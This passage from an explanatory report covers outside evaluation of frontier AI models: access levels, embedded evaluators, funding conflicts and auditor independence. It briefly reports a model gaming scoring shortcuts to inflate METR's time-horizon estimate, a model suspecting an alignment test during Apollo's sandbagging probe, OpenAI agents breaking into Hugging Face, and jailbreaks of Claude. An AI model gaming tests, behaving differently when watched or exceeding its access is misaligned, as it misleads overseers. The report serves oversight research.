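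The developer holds the data, so it could also publish only the favourable totals. It should therefore fix the categories and publication dates in advance and let outsiders check that the program counted correctly.

Incident reports can reveal faults that neither the tester nor the developer thought to look for. They can't show how common a fault is, because many users never report problems and publicity can cause a sudden rise in complaints. A report is much more useful if it includes the time, the product, the model name, the settings and, with the user's permission, the full conversation. A tester can then try to reproduce the failure, find out which versions have it, and add a similar question to the anchors to check whether a fix lasts.

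## What access do outside evaluators get?

A tester with an ordinary account can show that a product has got worse, but often can't tell why, and can't test a model before its release. To do more, outsiders need further access from the developer. The table lists the main forms of access, roughly ordered by how much the developer has to reveal.

| What the evaluator gets | Question it helps answer | Mistake it prevents |
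|---|---|---|
| The public product or API | What do users get today? | Relying on a launch score after the system has changed |
| The model before release | Is it safe to release? | Finding a danger only once people can use the model |
| A version without safeguards | What could someone do after getting past the filters? | Taking a refusal for an inability |
| The model's written reasoning | Why did it act as it did? | Assuming that a model that behaves well in an obvious test always does |
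| Token probabilities, or the right to train the model further | Can it do more than it shows? | Taking a rare or hidden behaviour for an absent one |
| Weights and internal activity | What is happening inside the model? | Missing a behaviour that no test prompt brings out |
| Internal documents and test records | What else did the developer find? | Taking the published results for typical ones |
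| Conversations with staff | How does the company work in practice? | Assuming that staff follow the written policy |

Reading GPT-5.5's written reasoning changed the interpretation of one of Apollo Research's tests. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, to see whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo found clear signs in the reasoning, in 52% of these samples, that the model suspected it was in an alignment test. Apollo found none in the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have been too confident that the model doesn't underperform deliberately.

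Evaluators can also use the full records of a test to discover that a score is too high. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers read the records, they found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the scoring. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

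Access to token probabilities lets an evaluator detect a rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator without this access needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities may find it with a single request. This works less well for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous idea in many ways.

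Evaluators have wanted to train models themselves since at least GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. ARC could not reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities until it had tested the final version and fine-tuned the model itself.

### Three proposed levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access in terms of the model, information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three access levels.

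| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as token probabilities, and fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see and change internal activity, and choose the training objective | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

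In this scheme, "black-box" access can also include training checkpoints, versions of the model without safeguards, and raw reasoning. Two evaluators with black-box access may therefore be able to answer very different questions.

The information developers share with evaluators varies just as widely. At the minimal level, the developer might only confirm whether its own tests agree with the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. At the substantial level, it would describe its methods and sample sizes, and at the comprehensive level, it would provide full reports and transcripts. Only the comprehensive level would let an evaluator check whether the developer had published just its best run.

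Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code doesn't define those standards in practical terms. It is more specific about time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Access was still short in autumn 2026, when Apollo got three days with GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio got four.

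A short evaluation can still find obvious weaknesses, but it leaves little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones, so it is better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. Over the 20 days of a longer evaluation, though, the developer may change the model and release a different version from the one the evaluator examined.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that this lets outsiders watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Outsiders who only test the finished model can do none of these things. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

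In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

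Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Most evaluators have weaker rights than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Anthropic could therefore still block an unfavourable review on one of the subjects that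 outsiders find hardest to check. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

These terms came from hard bargaining. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, published in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

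### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). The table compares two of these agreements with METR's at Anthropic. The terms for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes them at length. The other terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

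| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Under way by October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
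| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | Own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September give the developer time to fix problems before an assessor reveals them. This delay is reasonable when the problem is a weakness in a model's safeguards. There is less reason to delay a finding that a safety test was badly designed, because it helps attackers much less.

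METR's task at OpenAI is much narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It can sample checkpoints, read training and monitoring records, and choose what to investigate within that run. A second, broader review of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement. OpenAI states in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR proposed.

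Goodfire will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work could make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it expects to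 deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, though the pilots give outsiders more access than they had before.

The limit on conversations matters because staff know which questions to ask. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which could deter anyone with bad news. Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep a true finding out of a report.

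Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Readers can then learn that information exists without seeing it, as they would from a public list of tests without the scores. A sceptical reader may therefore find an evaluator's list of refusals more useful than another favourable result.

A larger gap is that Transluce can publish results only for released models, though it will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so the results withheld under the agreement are the ones the public is least likely to get any other way.

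### What governments and other evaluators receive

Government institutes also depend on voluntary access. In 2024 the American and British institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's knowledge of biology, its hacking and software skills, and its safeguards, and found that jailbreaks could get it to give answers it should have withheld (FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). Official status doesn't guarantee enough time for testing. The British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

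Governments can influence a release in ways that private evaluators can't. According to *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI showed the US government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before the launch in June 2026. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Such a briefing helps a government prepare, but it is not an independent test, because the developer chooses what to present.

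Charnock and colleagues note that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all include outside tests in their risk assessments before release. Some evaluators also get access to internal models without being embedded. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

### Why do developers limit access?

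Security is the most obvious reason to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator may hold working attacks on a model's safeguards, or a version of the model that refuses nothing. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later searched its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held more secrets would attract more determined attackers.

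Even token probabilities can reveal trade secrets. A typical language model summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, then multiplies it by a fixed table to get a score for every possible next token. Each set may contain 100,000 scores, but every set is a combination of the same h patterns. Someone who collects more than h complete sets can count the independent patterns to find h, a basic fact about the model's size. Evaluators need the probabilities for better measurements, so choosing more honest evaluators doesn't remove this risk, but a developer can reduce it by limiting how many requests they send.

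Developers also worry that embedded staff will carry ideas to rivals, even unintentionally. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has argued that publishing what drives the company's progress would help others go faster and so increase the risks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a real concern, but withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

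In its playbook, OpenAI also argues that outside tests can be wrong. A harness that doesn't preserve a model's earlier steps may make the model look weak. In the British institute's simulated hacking exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex.

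OpenAI is right about the errors, but most of them are reasons to give evaluators more access. An evaluator with a larger budget, more time and access to the model's reasoning is less likely to underestimate the model or mistake a trick for an ability. An evaluator who follows OpenAI's advice by using only the developer's recommended set-up, however, may miss what the developer missed. Running the test in both the developer's harness and the evaluator's own would show any difference in results. OpenAI also recommends that evaluators report their methods in detail, but subject to security and confidentiality, so the developer could still object to publishing details that readers need.

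Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and review reports, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this, as companies do for audits in other industries, and using standard terms so that each project doesn't begin with a negotiation.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers can allow much deeper testing without handing over a model. Through an interface, evaluators can see the model's internal activity or submit training data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For sharing documents, Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens, and secure reading rooms.

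Contracts can cover information that evaluators remember. The Indian Express reports that the companies discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team at Anthropic is walled off from its colleagues. The last two measures address leaks without affecting what evaluators can learn inside the company. Having an observer is more harmful, because employees may not criticise a manager's decision in front of another manager. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

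Sometimes the evaluator also has secrets, such as private test questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, could protect both the questions and the developer's weights. Each side would check which program the enclave was running, then send its material encrypted. The program would run the model on the questions and release only the agreed scores.

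Another method, a zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove that it ran a stated calculation on a particular model without revealing the weights. If the developer has published a hash of those weights beforehand, it cannot secretly substitute a stronger model for the test.

Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that these tools need to become more efficient for large calculations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. The tools also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations. An enclave could run a fixed set of biology questions, but an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong has to read the records and follow up on anything strange.

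### Access without published evidence

Embedded evaluators may see strong evidence that their readers never see. METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic shows that access can add a lot to an evaluation even when readers can't see much of the evidence behind it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement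 was consistent with its central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report alone could not have made that judgement confidently.

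Alongside this review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but thought they were justified.

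Readers can decide how much to trust a conclusion based on unpublished evidence by considering the evaluator's record and stated uncertainty. But other experts can't check that evidence for mistakes, and METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. A second evaluator with the same access could partly replace public checking. Anthropic could also release the evidence later, once it is no longer useful to rivals.

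The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much they matter. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that publishing the missing text would have somewhat disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In the November assessment, however, the missing evidence supported the main conclusions.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, which is much broader than the categories of redaction it announced in October. McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedding programme. The redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will behave under the new terms, although the companies still fear helping rivals.

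Even generous access is of limited use without enough people and time to use it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. That is roughly 140 working days. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

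### Researchers with no agreement

Most researchers will never get to work on site at a developer. They use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, such as trying to defeat a model's safeguards. A company's automated systems can't easily distinguish these researchers from attackers and may suspend their accounts. A good way to detect special treatment is to send test questions from accounts that hide the tester's identity, but this could also break a company's rules.

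In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A company would promise not to sue them for this work (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers so that the company didn't choose who tested its models, and suspended researchers could appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

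An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, but a promise that covers only people who report flaws promptly and don't harm users would give them little protection. The account rule is riskier, since an attacker who keeps access for another week can do damage that a later investigation won't undo. Vetting reduces this risk but excludes people without a university or organisation behind them.

A promise from a company also can't remove every legal risk. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. They reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. The decision left companies in control of account rules.

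Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, recommends a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a centre that passes reports to every affected company. The same attack often works on several developers' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. A shared centre would also create a record of flaws that no single developer could edit.

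## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

An outside evaluator can depend on a developer for money, model access, staff help and reputation. Removing one kind of dependence can leave the others in place. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

### Who pays the evaluators?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators recur in different developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help test.

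A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide much of the evaluators' funding. The paper found this funding more concentrated than chance would produce, but some concentration is expected because donors choose causes and tend to stick with them. Several evaluators could lose income at once if one large donor changed its priorities. The map includes only the funding that evaluators and donors disclose, so any hidden payments from developers would make evaluators more dependent on them than the map shows.

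METR gets its funding from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, which make donations, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the companies let it use their models for free, and METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Free use can be worth a lot to a nonprofit because testing agents is expensive.

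Other evaluators set different limits on taking money from companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and says in each public report whether it took any money. Epoch AI's *Support Us* says that the organisation does paid work for partners, discloses industry sponsorship, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Those shares give Epoch AI a stake in the whole industry, but little reason to favour one developer's score over another's.

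Accenture has a more direct conflict. The consulting firm has embedded evaluators at Anthropic and also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so an unfavourable evaluation could cost Accenture business unrelated to evaluation. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Readers can at least allow for a conflict that is disclosed at the outset, which they could not do while OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was secret.

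### Access on the developer's terms

Developers also decide whether an outside evaluation happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its provisions on having outsiders repeat its tests. OpenAI had promised outside testing only if it judged that a release needed it, and then only "when available and feasible".

Evaluators have little power to demand better terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had cut back its plans but still got only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. An evaluator that refuses such terms learns nothing about the model, but accepting them means putting its name on a rushed test.

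The terms have improved since METR's first projects. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part without any right to approve the public report.

METR assessed how each company used AI internally between mid-February and mid-March, instead of testing one model before its launch. It wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It designed the process to be repeated periodically and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A review on a fixed schedule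 is harder for a developer to rush than one done just before a release.

METR was open about the weaknesses of this process. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR revealing that it had taken part. A company that quit to avoid a bad report would therefore look like one that never joined, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. The same uncertainty protects silent firms in Dye's model. Naming the participants at the start would remove this uncertainty, but fewer companies might agree to take part.

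Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although a customer or regulator might want them. It also withheld some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

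Any careful evaluator leaves out weak claims, but its report will be biased if it drops weak criticism more readily than weak praise. Suppose an evaluator has ten criticisms and ten compliments, all equally well supported, and drops six criticisms but only two compliments. Its report will contain twice as much praise as criticism, even if every statement is true. METR did not say whether it had applied the same standard to favourable claims. It stands by its conclusions, and attributes some of its omissions to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

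### Friends, colleagues and employees

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate frontier AI. METR lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy teams. It works in a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies. NPR reports that METR has disclosed close personal relationships between people working on one of its evaluations and AI company staff.

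Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. Excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer could leave too few people who understand how companies train models. An evaluator can still keep those people from judging their friends' work. If it only discloses the friendships, readers can't tell whether one of them softened a conclusion.

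Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to explain its records and point out problems. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that this can be risky for employees, or at least that some of them believe it is. OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response.

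KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives Balesni's and Korbak's accounts of why they were fired. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that he suspected he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

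Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found problems beyond those the researchers described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

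Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The accounts may partly overlap, since OpenAI could sincerely have regarded a conversation with METR as a breach while Korbak regarded it as part of his job.

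Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Still, according to Balesni, former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't judge which conversations are safe. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

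### When a harsh finding helps the developer

Evaluators build their reputations on important findings, which usually require access to the newest models. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers can use alarming results to advertise a model's abilities by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings appear in system cards. The more developers do this, the more readers will suspect evaluators of helping with publicity.

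A frightening result is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator is independent. It is better evidence if the evaluator publishes a finding that has no commercial use to the developer, such as that the developer's safeguards failed or that it overstated a score.

### Auditors chosen by their clients

Money, access and reputation all become harder problems when a company selects its own auditor. Suppose a lenient report raises the auditor's chance of being hired again by d, and that future work is worth V to the auditor. If someone discovers a false report, which happens with probability q, the auditor loses L. Leniency pays if

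d × V > q × L

If leniency raises an auditor's chance of a new contract from 40% to 90%, and the contract is worth $1 million, leniency gains the auditor $500,000 on average. With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter a purely self-interested auditor. Honest people can also drift towards their client's view without noticing.

New AI rules don't necessarily make evaluators independent. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain" a third party to audit their compliance, but each developer still picks its own auditor.

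The best experimental evidence on changing this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years and could lose its licence for a false report. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

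*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that covered 2009 and 2010. The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

| Change | What happened at the selected plants | Effect on the auditor's choice |
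|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose the auditor by lottery | A lenient report no longer wins repeat business, so d falls |
| Central pay | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund | The plant can't offer a higher fee for a better report |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of readings, usually within weeks | Discovery is more likely, so q rises |
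| Accuracy pay, second year only | Auditors received between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well they matched the back-checks | A false report costs more, so L rises |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which let them compare the auditors' honesty. Their results imply these figures for all pollutants combined.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap |
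|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Plants in the new system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to invent readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For soot and other particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

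Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system. The improvement therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

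The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of plants that were likely to be penalised.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that step was not randomised. They also cautioned that the results might not apply elsewhere, and that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

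### Gujarat's lessons for AI

The Gujarat result most relevant to AI is that the same auditors reported more honestly under different rules. A developer therefore can't settle doubts about an evaluator by pointing to its good character. But the 80% improvement doesn't predict how much similar rules would improve AI evaluation. Nothing suggests that frontier AI evaluators routinely invent results, so there is less false reporting to remove.

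Back-checks would work well for fixed benchmarks because a developer can preserve a model version for a second evaluator to test, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But the checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and inspectors repeat each with a probability of 20%, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one. For an evaluator that publishes three biased reports a year, the chance is only 49%. Someone should therefore repeat part of nearly every important AI evaluation.

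A repeated test can't reveal a danger that neither evaluator looked for, and paying evaluators for matching each other's results could discourage them from looking carefully. In Gujarat the back-check was a reasonable measure of the truth, but two honest AI evaluators may disagree because one used better prompts or read the records more carefully. METR's reviewers, for example, halved their estimate for GPT-5.4 by finding shortcuts that the automatic scoring had missed. An evaluator whose pay depended on matching a less careful one would lose money for finding such shortcuts.

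Gujarat also had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could close a plant for not filing an audit, though about 30% of plants still filed none each year. AI has few agreed numerical limits, and developers can usually refuse an evaluation. Better evaluators alone would not reproduce Gujarat's fall in emissions, which depended on penalties as well as honest reports.

### Lotteries, pooled money and second opinions

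Random assignment would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator that criticised it, but it requires enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. In some subjects, such as biological weapons, only two or three evaluators might be qualified.

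Evaluators would also have to learn a company's systems and satisfy its security rules before they could start. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have to learn a lot about each client. A workable version for AI might be to assign each developer an evaluator at random for three years and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

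Pooling the money is easier. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No evaluator would then depend on a fee from the company it was testing. But the companies may all prefer lenient evaluators, so they should not control the grants, even jointly. An independent board could award the money, and contributions could be fixed for several years so that a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report.

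Six companies promised the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Placing six evaluators in each company would take 36 people and, at an assumed $500,000 per person per year, cost $18 million a year, which companies of this size can afford. Finding the people would be harder, since 36 is more than METR's whole technical staff. A pooled fund should therefore pay for training as well as evaluations. Even with such a fund, a developer could still refuse to give evaluators access.

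Using several evaluators helps if they examine the same question and don't share a bias. If each has a 50% chance of missing a problem, independently of the others, the chance that four all miss it is about 6%. If they miss it for a shared reason, such as a record none of them is allowed to see, the chance stays at 50% however many evaluators there are. Concentrated funding makes evaluators more likely to miss the same problems. OpenAI's four assessors have mostly separate assignments, so they examine more questions than one would, but few of their findings get a second opinion.

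### The Forum's conditions and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation in its letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the letter on September 18, 2026.

| Condition | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by a developer, no other significant business with it, no pay that depends on findings, and full editorial control | The developer may still choose the evaluator and decide whether to invite it back |
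| Different viewpoints | Several expert organisations, free to say where they disagree | Whether any two must examine the same question |
| Transparency | Publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with narrow and time-limited redactions, and direct contact with the board | Who settles a dispute over a redaction |
| Protection from retaliation | Reasonable protection from lawsuits and funding that survives an unflattering report | Protection for company employees who speak to evaluators |
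| Access | The same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff | Who checks that the developer has provided it |

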